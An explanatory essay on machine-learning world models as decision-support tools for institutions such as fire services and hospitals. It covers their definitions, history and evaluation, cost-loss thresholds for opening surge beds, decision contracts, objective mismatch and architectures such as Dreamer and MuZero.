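# World models as decision-support systems: building them, validating them and relying on them for institutional choices

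## What a world model is and how an institution can use one

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment will change, especially in response to possible actions. A person or program can try an action in the model before taking it in the world. Researchers first built world models for robots and game-playing programs. The idea is also relevant to emergency services, hospitals, city governments and companies, which have to choose among actions they cannot test beforehand.

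*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, opens with a decision of this kind. A wildfire is moving towards a densely populated suburb, and the incident commander needs to know which evacuation routes are still passable, which hospitals are within reach and where the power grid is likely to fail next. Forecasting tools for these questions exist, but they run separately, and conditions change faster than analysts can follow. A world model could represent the roads, grid and hospitals together and update continuously, so the commander could test an evacuation plan before ordering it. Zhang and colleagues use this hypothetical case to illustrate what the technology might do.

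### The elements of a decision

Take one part of the commander's problem: whether to send residents out by the northern road, the southern road or both. Researchers describe such a problem as a loop. Someone acts, the action changes the situation, new information comes in, and the next action follows. The formal version of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds an account of the whole field on it, with these terms:

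| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | The full situation at time $t$, which nobody sees whole | Fire, wind, traffic, power lines |
| Observation | $o_t$ | The part of the situation that reaches the decision-maker | Sensor readings, calls, aerial images |
| Action | $a_t$ | What the decision-maker does | Open the northern road |
| History | $h_t$ | All observations and actions so far | The night's log |
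| Policy | $\pi$ | A rule that says which action to take in which situation | "Use the northern road unless smoke covers it" |
| Reward | $r_t$ | A number that scores a step | Residents brought to safety |

A "policy" in this technical sense is a decision rule. A government policy, such as a school closure or a tax, is better called a measure to avoid confusion.

The situation develops according to $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, which means that the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. Nobody can write down $p$ for a fire in a town, so a world model uses a learned approximation, $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers adjusted during training. Because the true state is hidden, many models first condense the history into a compact internal summary, called a latent state, $z_t$, and use it to predict what comes next.

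To examine a plan, the program starts from its summary of the present, adds the plan's first action and predicts the next situation. It then treats that prediction as the new present, adds the second action and predicts again, up to a chosen horizon. This imagined future is called a rollout. The program scores the plan by adding up the rewards along the rollout, and it repeats the procedure many times to get a spread of scores, since the same plan can turn out well or badly. Any error in an early step carries into all the later ones. The score also depends on what the reward counts. Zhu takes the reward as given for simplicity but notes that designing it is a separate engineering problem, and that a robot's reward may involve success, time, energy and safety. A fire service would have to decide how to weigh an hour's delay against a risk to its crews.

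### A strict and a broad reading

Researchers disagree about which models count as world models. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow definition from a broad one. Under the narrow definition, a world model predicts what would happen if an agent took certain actions, and how good the result would be. The broad definition includes any model that predicts or generates future states of the world, whether or not anyone uses it to make decisions.

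A model in the broad sense may estimate $P(\text{future} \mid h_t)$, how likely a future is given the history $h_t$. A model in the strict sense estimates $P(\text{future} \mid h_t, do(a))$, where $do(a)$ marks an intervention, an action set from outside. Suppose past commanders ordered early evacuations only when a fire already looked exceptionally dangerous. Early evacuations would then be associated with bad outcomes in the records. A model trained to continue those records could correctly predict a bad outcome after an early order, but would still mislead a commander deciding whether to give one.

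Under the single name Yu and colleagues find at least six research objects, which overlap:

| Object | What it does | What researchers usually measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned environment model | Predicts what follows from a given action, often with the reward | Results of the policies and plans it supports |
| Latent imagination model | Runs the future forward in a compact internal summary | Quality of rollouts, predicted rewards, control |
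| Future-video predictor | Generates the next stretch of a video | Visual fidelity, physical plausibility |
| Interactive neural simulator | Generates an environment step by step while a user or program acts in it | Coherence over time, correct ranking of policies |
| Latent predictive representation | Predicts abstract features of what comes next, without pictures | Usefulness of the features for planning and other tasks |
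| Synthetic-data engine or executable planner | Produces example trajectories or plans for another system | Improvement in the other system |

The right-hand column matters most to an institution. Showing that a model generates convincing video does not show that it ranks two evacuation plans correctly, and Yu and colleagues find that researchers sometimes claim more for a model's usefulness than their tests can support. They do not object to video metrics as such, and a film studio that wants plausible video can judge a model by its video.

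Researchers also disagree about what a world model is for. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into work that builds internal representations to understand how the world operates and work that predicts future states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts understanding first, on the grounds that a model can generate plausible futures and still miss the hidden causes on which control depends. This is a fair warning about models that have only ever continued old patterns. But an outsider cannot inspect understanding directly, so an institution will mostly have to judge it through predictions, especially about unusual conditions and untried actions.

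The strict reading suits any institution choosing between options. The broad one is still useful because some decisions need only a good prediction of something the decision-maker cannot influence.

### From small-scale models to a product category

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and test actions on it before taking them. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) describes similar ideas from Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats in a maze behave as if they had an internal map, and from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Early AI programs also planned with models, which programmers wrote by hand. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson's 1971 planning system listed the conditions each action required and the effects it would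 have.

Learned models followed in the 1980s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey, describes the basic method. One network, the controller, acts, and a second learns to predict the controller's next input from its earlier inputs and actions. Once its predictions are accurate, the second network can stand in for the environment. By 1989 researchers had used this method to teach a controller to back up a model truck. Around 1990 several researchers extended it separately. Schmidhuber used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture learned a model from experience, planned on simulated experience and acted in one loop. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden had one network propose a plan, then improved the plan by running it through a chain of learned models.

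Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized the phrase "world model" in *World Models*, which they presented as a distillation of the earlier papers. Their agent had a vision part that compressed each frame of a video game into a few numbers, a memory part that predicted the next set of numbers given an action, and a very small controller. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random and trained the vision and memory parts on them. The vision part had about 4.3 million adjustable parameters and the controller had 867. With vision alone, the agent averaged 632 points over 100 trials, with large swings. Adding the memory part raised the average to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. While driving, the agent used the memory part's internal state only as a hint of what was coming and did not simulate possible futures. In a second experiment, Ha and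 Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside the learned model, then transferred it to the actual game. This is closer to what an institution would do when it tests a plan in simulation. However, both environments were games, where a random agent could easily gather data, and a fire service cannot gather data on evacuations that way.

Since then the term has spread well beyond agents. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to data, since large collections of video are much easier to obtain than records of actions and their results, and partly to more powerful video generators, which made predicting future images look like a way to model the world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, generates explorable scenes in real time, but at release these stayed coherent for only a few minutes. By mid-2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, the firms pursuing world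 models included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent, along with start-ups such as World Labs, AMI Labs and Odyssey.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

In June 2026, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* with World Labs, the company she co-founded. The essay sorts world models by the part of the decision loop that they produce.

A renderer produces observations, usually images for people to look at. It can show a city from above in convincing detail, but the buildings may lose their shape when a viewer tries to drive between them. A simulator produces states, which describe geometry, physics and change in a form that a person or program can use in calculations. A planner takes an observation and a goal and produces actions. For the wildfire, a renderer could show the smoke over the northern road, a simulator could estimate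 when the fire will reach that road, and a planner could propose closing it.

The division gives buyers a quick first question to ask about any product. But, as the Shanghai team points out, it classifies a model's outputs and leaves open what the model has learned internally. The same model may produce pictures, states or actions depending on how someone queries it. Li expects the categories to merge into one system. She also calls simulation the most consequential of the three, though her company sells Marble, which generates three-dimensional environments for simulation. Her argument may still be right, since a planner needs some way to work out the consequences of actions.

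### Neighbouring kinds of model

In a conventional simulator, engineers write the rules. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, notes that a commercial game world uses millions of lines of code for gravity, collisions and lighting, whereas a generative world model learns comparable behaviour in training and stores it in the network's weights. Conventional simulation is mature, but specialists need a long time to build each new environment, and Zhang and colleagues expect learned models to reduce that time. However, engineers can't read a learned rule as they can a written one; they can only test it. The distinction between the two approaches is not sharp, since Li uses the term "simulator" for physics engines as well as learned models, and Pang and Sayama's design for companies combines machine-learning models with hand-written business rules in a single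 engine.

A digital twin is a model of one particular thing, such as a factory or a city, that operators keep updated with data from the real one. The term doesn't specify how the model works, so a twin may contain a world model, a conventional simulator or only a live map.

Plain forecasts are harder to classify. GraphCast, a learned weather model, takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the next state and repeats, which is a full rollout. But no one chooses an action inside it. The Shanghai team therefore calls it a structured scientific simulator and denies that it is an "agentic" world model, though the broad reading would include it. For the commander, this classification matters less than whether an order changes what is being forecast. The same wind forecast can be used for every evacuation plan because an evacuation order does not change the wind. But the order does change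 the traffic, so a traffic forecast that ignores it is wrong once the order goes out.

The sharpest dispute is over whether language models count as world models. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two by what they predict: a language model predicts what comes next in text, and a world model predicts how an environment may change in response to an action. Zhu is less sure of this distinction. Language models are trained on text full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach them something about cause and effect. Ding and colleagues review systems that use language models as world models in this way, for example in navigation. Both positions can be right, since a language model may contain a usable picture of some environment even if nobody has checked how accurate it is. An institution that asks a chatbot what a road closure will do is using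 it as a world model in the strict sense, and needs the same evidence it would demand for any other world model.

The Shanghai team also limits which models of society count as world models. As a speculative extension, it would include models of small organisations or narrowly defined institutional processes, where the participants, rules, possible interventions and time horizon are clear. It would exclude an unconstrained model of a whole nation, because large societies are open systems, people may change their behaviour once they know of a prediction, and different groups want different outcomes. The team also advises against using such models for automated governance or for high-stakes decisions about individuals and social groups. The objections to a national model are strong reasons to doubt any model meant to cover everything, but they are weaker against a model of one epidemic or one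 market with a stated set of measures. Such a model falls somewhere between a small organisation and a nation, so the team's two examples do not settle whether it counts.

### Three uses

An institution can use a world model to forecast, to compare options, or to recommend or take an action.

In forecasting, the model predicts what is likely to happen and people decide what to do about it. The commander learns that the fire has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the northern road by dawn. These percentages need to be accurate, meaning that over many forecasts, about seven in ten of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen.

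To compare options, people draw up plans and the model simulates each one. The model has to respond correctly to the differences between plans, but some errors don't affect the comparison. For example, a model that overstates the duration of every evacuation by twenty minutes still puts the plans in the right order. The same error matters when a plan must meet a fixed limit, such as the hour at which the fire cuts the road.

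A program that recommends or takes actions searches for a plan itself, then hands it to a person or carries it out. Pang and Sayama give the example of a subscription company that wants to lose fewer customers. At present a manager specifies the whole campaign, such as sending a 10 per cent discount to subscribers who pay more than 10 dollars a month, fall into a certain risk group and live in households above their city's median income. With a business world model, the manager would state only the goal of reducing the rate of departures by 2 per cent while targeting no more than 20,000 subscribers and losing no more than 0.01 per cent of revenue. In the example, the system proposes two campaigns, each estimated to reduce the rate by 2.1 per cent, one with no loss of revenue and the other with a loss of 0.01 per cent. The manager picks one and the system carries it out.

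The figures are illustrative, but they show how much this use depends on the model's accuracy. The two campaigns differ by a hundredth of a per cent of revenue, so the ranking is reliable only if the model's errors are smaller than that. Pang and Sayama also report a case study in which their system recommended options that met the target within the revenue limit. Only a campaign in the market could show whether subscribers would then behave as estimated.

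The three uses also differ in how far they take a model from its training conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which someone uses it. It can come from outside, since a model trained on twenty years of forest fires may be used in a drier summer or near a new suburb. The decisions themselves can also cause it. If a program recommends a route that no commander has ever opened, following that advice produces traffic that appears nowhere in the program's data. Yu and colleagues call this policy-induced distribution shift. A forecaster who changes nothing faces mostly the outside kind, while a program that searches freely through thousands of plans will often arrive at unfamiliar ones, where accuracy on past cases gives the least assurance.

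In the autumn of 2026 these uses are at very different stages. Forecasting is routine in at least one field, since weather services run learned models every day. Comparison inside a learned model is currently used mainly by companies that build machines. Tran reports that Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, generates rare situations such as emergency braking and sudden cut-ins to train and test its driving policies. She lists industrial plants and healthcare as longer-term work. Zhang and colleagues write that some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots that choose their own actions operate reliably within bounded domains, while most robot demonstrations remain short, narrow tasks in laboratories. They describe what a model could do for city planning and crisis response, and Pang and Sayama's system is a reference design with a case study. Newer sources change little. On its *Research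 & Insights* page, World Labs announced a new model, Atlas, on 1 September and the company's move to the chip maker AMD on 28 September, but these announcements concern products and ownership. In October, Zhu still listed the evaluation of world models for decision-making as an open challenge. A public body that used a world model today to choose between measures would be running a pilot.

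## Stating the decision the model must serve

Before such a pilot starts, the institution has to write down the decision that the model will inform. Whether the model is good enough depends on which actions are available, which outcomes matter, how far ahead it must predict, when the answer is due and how serious each kind of error would be. A hospital model can therefore be excellent for one decision and useless for another.

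Suppose a health authority decides every Monday whether to open surge intensive-care beds, which are extra beds it can staff for a short time. Opening them costs 2 million. If patients outnumber the normal beds while the surge beds are closed, the overload costs 10 million. These figures are invented, and a real authority would need its own.

### When to open the beds

Let $p$ be the probability of an overload. Keeping the surge beds closed costs $10p$ million on average. Opening them costs 2 million whether or not there is an overload, provided they avert the whole loss. The authority should therefore open them when $10p > 2$, or $p > 0.2$. In general, a precaution that costs $C$ and averts a loss $L$ is worth taking when $p > C/L$. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Palmer and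 Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should take whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

The rule shows which forecasting errors matter:

| True probability | Forecast | The authority | Better choice | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Opens | Open | None |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | Keeps closed | Open | 1 million |
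| 0.10 | 0.25 | Opens | Keep closed | 1 million |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | Keeps closed | Open | 0.1 million |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | Keeps closed | Open | 7 million |

The first forecast is off by 0.3 and costs nothing, because any forecast between 0.6 and 0.9 leads the authority to open the beds. The second is off by half as much but costs 1 million, because it leads the authority to keep the beds closed. Keeping them closed costs 3 million on average, and opening them would have cost 2 million. A score that averaged the size of the errors would rank the second forecast higher.

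An error costs money only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of 0.2, and then it costs $|10p - 2|$ million on average. The authority therefore needs accuracy around 0.2, where a modest error can change the decision. The loss is small when $p$ is close to 0.2, as the fourth row shows, and large when the model places a high-risk week below 0.2.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a season of forecasts. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, calculates the average expense by charging $C$ for every warning, right or wrong, and $L$ for every missed event. Suppose overloads threaten in 10 of 50 weeks, and the model warns of eight, misses two and raises six false alarms. The average expense is then $(14 \times 2 + 2 \times 10)/50 = 0.96$ million a week. Without a forecast, it would be 2 million a week whether the beds were opened every week or never. With perfect forecasts,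 it would be 0.4 million. This example favours the model because a forecast's relative value is greatest when $C/L$ equals the usual frequency of the event, and here both are 0.2.

A second authority receives the same warnings and faces the same overloads, but its opening cost is 6 million. It would spend 2.08 million a week if it followed the warnings and 2 million if it ignored them. In *Predictability and Economic Value*, Richardson uses the cost-loss model to examine how the benefit of a forecast varies between users in this way, and how probabilities compare with yes-or-no forecasts. If the second authority received probabilities instead of warnings, it could apply its own threshold of 0.6. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

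The rule assumes that the surge beds avert the whole loss. If they avert only half, the threshold rises to $2/5 = 0.4$, and if they avert less than a fifth, opening them is never worthwhile. The authority therefore needs an estimate of what the beds achieve as well as a forecast of demand. The rule also assumes one yes-or-no choice and an authority that cares only about average costs. Somebody also has to put deaths and delayed operations into the same unit as nurses' wages. If the board values the loss from an overload at 20 million, the threshold falls to 0.1, and different errors become important.

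### The decision contract

Yu and colleagues propose that developers state such conditions in a decision contract. In one sentence, it declares a model to be a world model for a certain family of tasks, class of policies, way of specifying actions, horizon and use. Their full version has nine fields, which the health authority could fill in like this:

| Field | What to declare | Surge beds |
|---|---|---|
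| Task family | Settings, observations and measure of success | Intensive-care demand in the authority's hospitals; total cost |
| Policy class | The kind of decision rule or decision-maker | Rules that open the beds above a stated probability |
| Action interface | How users specify an action | All surge beds open or all closed |
| Decision use | What the model is for | Prediction |
| Task-relevant features | Variables on which to judge the model | Patients needing a bed; overload or no overload |
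| Horizon | How far ahead the model predicts | The week that starts seven days after the decision |
| Deployment regime | Where and how the model runs | Live hospital data, with staff taking the decision |
| Allowed supervision | Data the model may learn from | Admissions, test results, records of earlier openings |
| Uncertainty interface | How the model reports uncertainty | A probability of overload |

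Yu and colleagues wrote this list for robots, and it has two gaps for an institution. First, it has no field for the deadline. If nurses need a week's notice, a forecast has to be ready on Monday, and a better one on Wednesday comes too late. Second, it covers the cost of each kind of error only indirectly, through the measure of success. The authority should write both costs into the contract, because the 0.2 threshold depends on them.

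A contract also limits what anyone can later claim for the model. Suppose a manager wants to use the model to decide whether to postpone planned operations. Postponement is a new action that directly changes demand for beds, so earlier success at forecasting demand doesn't show that the model can predict the effect of postponing.

### What each use demands

The entry under "decision use" determines most of the evidence the authority should ask for. Yu and colleagues distinguish six uses:

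| Use | Evidence it demands | A surge-bed version |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Plausible futures that match records kept out of training | How likely is an overload? |
| Policy evaluation | Values and rankings of fixed policies that agree with reality | Which of three opening rules costs least over a winter? |
| Planning | Correct effects of changed actions, and correct outcomes over the whole horizon | In which of the next six weeks should the beds be open? |
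| Policy optimisation | Real improvement over a baseline, and tests for policies that exploit the model's errors | Which rule, out of all possible ones, is best? |
| Synthetic data | Better results from another system that learns from the generated data | Can simulated epidemics help train a second forecasting model? |
| Representation | An internal summary that keeps the distinctions planning needs | Can other hospital tools reuse the model's summary? |

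They also arrange the evidence on an eight-level ladder, which runs from output that looks plausible to decisions that turn out better.

Claim/evidence mismatch occurs when a developer supports a claim about one use of a model with evidence that supports only a weaker claim. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary models of a robot arm. The first generates excellent video but shows much the same smooth grasp whatever command the gripper receives. The second has visible flaws in its images but correctly predicts whether a given grip will touch the object and lift it. The third produces no images but supports accurate planning and ranks policies well. If the first model's developer cited its image quality as proof that it can compare plans, the evidence wouldn't support the claim, and a buyer who ranked the models by their video would choose the wrong one.

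Real benchmarks show the same divergence. According to Yu and colleagues, WorldArena compared sixteen measures of video quality with tests of usefulness, and the two ranked models differently. RoboWM-Bench found that video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the generated actions. Yet Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty works whose claims most plausibly concern decisions and found that only about a dozen checked whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly.

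*ProWorld* (2026) gives evidence that fits the claim that its model can be used to evaluate robot policies. It compares success rates in the model with real success rates for 12 pairs of policy and task, and finds a correlation of 0.95, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. This is good evidence that the model can rank policies, though the sample is small. It is weaker evidence for a decision with a fixed threshold, because on the line fitted to the results, a policy that really succeeds 20 per cent of the time scores about 27 per cent in the model. An error of that size could put a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold like the authority's 0.2.

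Yu and colleagues argue that models meant for decisions should be tested on decisions, and they accept that this part of their argument is close to trivial. They also make an empirical claim, which could be false, that easier measures often diverge from usefulness and can even reverse the order of the models. They do not object to an easy measure if someone has shown that it tracks usefulness.

### Accurate predictions and poor decisions

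The main evidence for the empirical claim comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, coined the term objective mismatch for a gap between two goals. Developers train a model to make the recorded next states as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The controller then uses the model to find the actions with the highest expected reward:

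$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big]$$

The reward does not appear in the first formula, so training treats an error that ruins a plan like any other error of the same size.

Lambert and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also lead to better control. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They then compared the models' scores for one-step prediction with the rewards a controller earned using them. A correlation of 1 would mean that better prediction always came with better control. For cartpole, the correlation was 0.59 on records of expert runs, 0.34 on records gathered during learning and −0.06 on samples from across all possible situations. For half-cheetah, the figures were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19.

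In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. Such models therefore exist close to good ones, but the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training produces them. The correlations are better evidence of how often this happens, though they come from two simulated tasks and one learning method.

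There is a theoretical case for accuracy all the same. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a result that limits how wrong a model can be about a policy's value:

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

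The left side is the difference between the policy's value in the model and in reality. On the right, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the model's error on the kind of data it learned from, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. A more accurate model tightens the limit. But if $\gamma$ is 0.99, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the errors by 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use unless the errors are tiny. Making the model more accurate on old data also doesn't remove the second term. Wei and colleagues call the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation "highly nuanced", which fits the mixed correlations.

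A model's accuracy one step ahead can be a poor guide to how well it plans for distant goals. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports tests of three versions of LeWorldModel, which predicts in a latent state. As one-step error fell from 0.829 to 0.410 to 0.116 of the error made by assuming that nothing moves, planning success on nearby goals rose from 78 to 84 to 94 per cent. With more distant goals, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. A contract therefore needs a horizon, because a model that predicts tomorrow's admissions very well may be the wrong choice for a decision about the week after next.

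One cause is how such a planner measures progress. It looks for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to that of the goal, but two states can be close in the model's latent representation even when it is hard to get from one to the other, for example because a wall separates them. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), planning success was 26, 88 or 98 per cent depending on the training objective, and selecting models by prediction loss favoured the wrong ones.

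Another cause is that only some variables affect the choice. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a simulated agent that has to head for the correct goal and avoid a hazard. When the experimenters added noise to one variable that the choice depended on, 35 of 240 runs ended in the hazard and 8 ran out of time. The model's total error did not predict which runs would fail. The problem also occurs outside neural networks. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds it in world models that language models write as program code, where a check on sampled moves can miss a rule that decides the game.

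Developers can train a model for the decision itself. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near the best course of action, and cartpole controllers then learned from less data. But this requires knowing the best course beforehand. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) adjusted a video model according to how well a robot policy performed after practising inside it. Across five simulators, policies succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often than with a standard method, even though the model's next-frame error was 17 per cent higher. Their method needs 30 trial runs in the target simulator for each adjustment, and they report no tests on real robots. A health authority has no comparable simulator in which to try out openings, but it can still weight errors by their cost, since it knows the costs are 2 million and 10 million.

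Specialising a model for one task can also make it less reliable for others. Lambert and colleagues trained models to balance a pole at the centre of a track, then tested them at other positions. Control held up near the centre but deteriorated further away, where the training data were sparse. The authority runs a similar risk if it tunes a model to be accurate around 0.2. If the cost of opening the beds rose to 6 million, the threshold would move to 0.6, and previously harmless errors could start to change decisions.

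## Choosing an architecture

The surge-bed contract requires a model, trained on hospital records, that estimates the probability of overload one week ahead. Several designs could do this. They differ in what they learn to predict, which affects how much data they need, whether their predictions change with the actions taken and how easily an outsider can check them. Most were developed for games, robotics or weather forecasting, so the authority also has to judge how well they would work in a hospital.

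### Latent dynamics models

A latent dynamics model predicts how its latent state changes after an action. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent used an early version. The usual reference point today is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Its latent state combines a memory $m_t$ that follows a fixed rule with a component $z_t$ that the model draws at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this split lets the model remember the past and still forecast a range of futures.

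| Part | Formula | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Carries forward earlier weeks and decisions |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid m_t, o_t)$ | Adds what this week's figures reveal |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid m_t)$ | Guesses $z_t$ before the figures arrive |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(r_t \mid m_t, z_t)$ | Estimates the week's cost |
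| Continuation predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(c_t \mid m_t, z_t)$ | Estimates whether the winter season goes on |
| Decoder | $\hat o_t \sim p(o_t \mid m_t, z_t)$ | Turns the summary back into admission figures |

In a rollout no new figures arrive, so the model takes $z_t$ from the dynamics predictor and continues from there. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

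$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid m_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid m_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid m_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The prediction loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the recorded observation, reward and continuation. The other two losses compare $q$, the encoder's distribution for $z_t$, with $p$, the predictor's distribution for it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds one distribution fixed in each loss, so the dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder, and the representation loss trains the encoder to produce summaries that are easier to predict. If the representation loss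 had too much weight, the encoder would produce summaries that are trivial to predict but contain no useful information. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues give it a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight and switch off both KL losses once the divergence falls below 1.

With one set of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, which took up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Even the benchmark that Hafner and colleagues use to test learning from little data allows 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. By comparison, an authority that decides once a week makes about 520 decisions in ten years.

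*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced the successor, Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to find diamonds in the game from recorded play alone. This is closer to the position of a hospital, which has records but cannot experiment freely. However, the model has a short memory and tracks the player's inventory imprecisely, which would be a serious fault in a model that has to count beds. Other versions change one part at a time. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with TWISTER, which also uses a transformer, and R2I, which uses a state-space network designed for long sequences. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes R2-Dreamer, which aligns the latent state with the encoder's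 output.

Su, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *Graph World Models for Constrained Epidemic Policy Planning*, apply the design to a problem much like the authority's. Their model, EpiMind, keeps a latent state for each region and passes information between regions that people travel between. Its actions are the strictness of local restrictions and the allocation of vaccine, hospital capacity and money. It adds three terms to a Dreamer-style loss, for accuracy over several steps, for the effects of actions and for calibration. Su and colleagues tested it on five simulated regions:

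| Model | Error in weekly admissions per 100,000 | Cumulative error over five steps | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, which repeats the latest value | 1.563 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Ridge regression with actions | 0.341 | 0.068 | 84 |
| Latent model without links between regions | 0.211 | 0.070 | 92,972 |
| EpiMind | 0.156 | 0.036 | 92,972 |

Ridge regression is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty on large weights. With 84 parameters, it cut persistence's error by more than three quarters, and over five steps it did as well as a latent model a thousand times its size. EpiMind was better than both, and its advantage over five steps held in all three training runs. But the regions came from a simulator in which infections spread along travel links, which gave a model with such links an advantage. EpiMind also overpredicted admissions under light restrictions and underpredicted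 them under strict ones, so it exaggerated the effect of restrictions.

### Models that predict only what planning needs

A Dreamer model learns mainly by reconstructing its inputs. Hafner and colleagues found that performance on 14 tasks depended far more on the reconstruction loss than on predicting rewards. But hospital records contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to beds, and a small model might perform better if it left that information out.

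MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), leaves out everything except what a planner needs. One network turns past observations into a hidden state. Another takes the hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A third reads off the value, which is the total reward expected from there on, and a policy. Training runs the model forward for $K = 5$ steps and minimises

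$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r_t^k) + \ell^v(v_{t+k}, \hat v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat\pi_t^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $\ell$ measures the gap between a prediction, marked with a hat, and its target. The reward target is the reward the program received. The value target adds up rewards over later steps and ends with an estimate from a search through possible moves. The policy target is the distribution of moves that the search favoured. The last term keeps the parameters small. No term measures how well the model reproduces the board or the screen, so the hidden state does not have to correspond to anything real. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It used 20 billion frames for its best Atari results.

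Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a theory. It uses the Bellman operator, which computes the expected reward for one step under a policy $\pi$ plus the discounted value $v$ of the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

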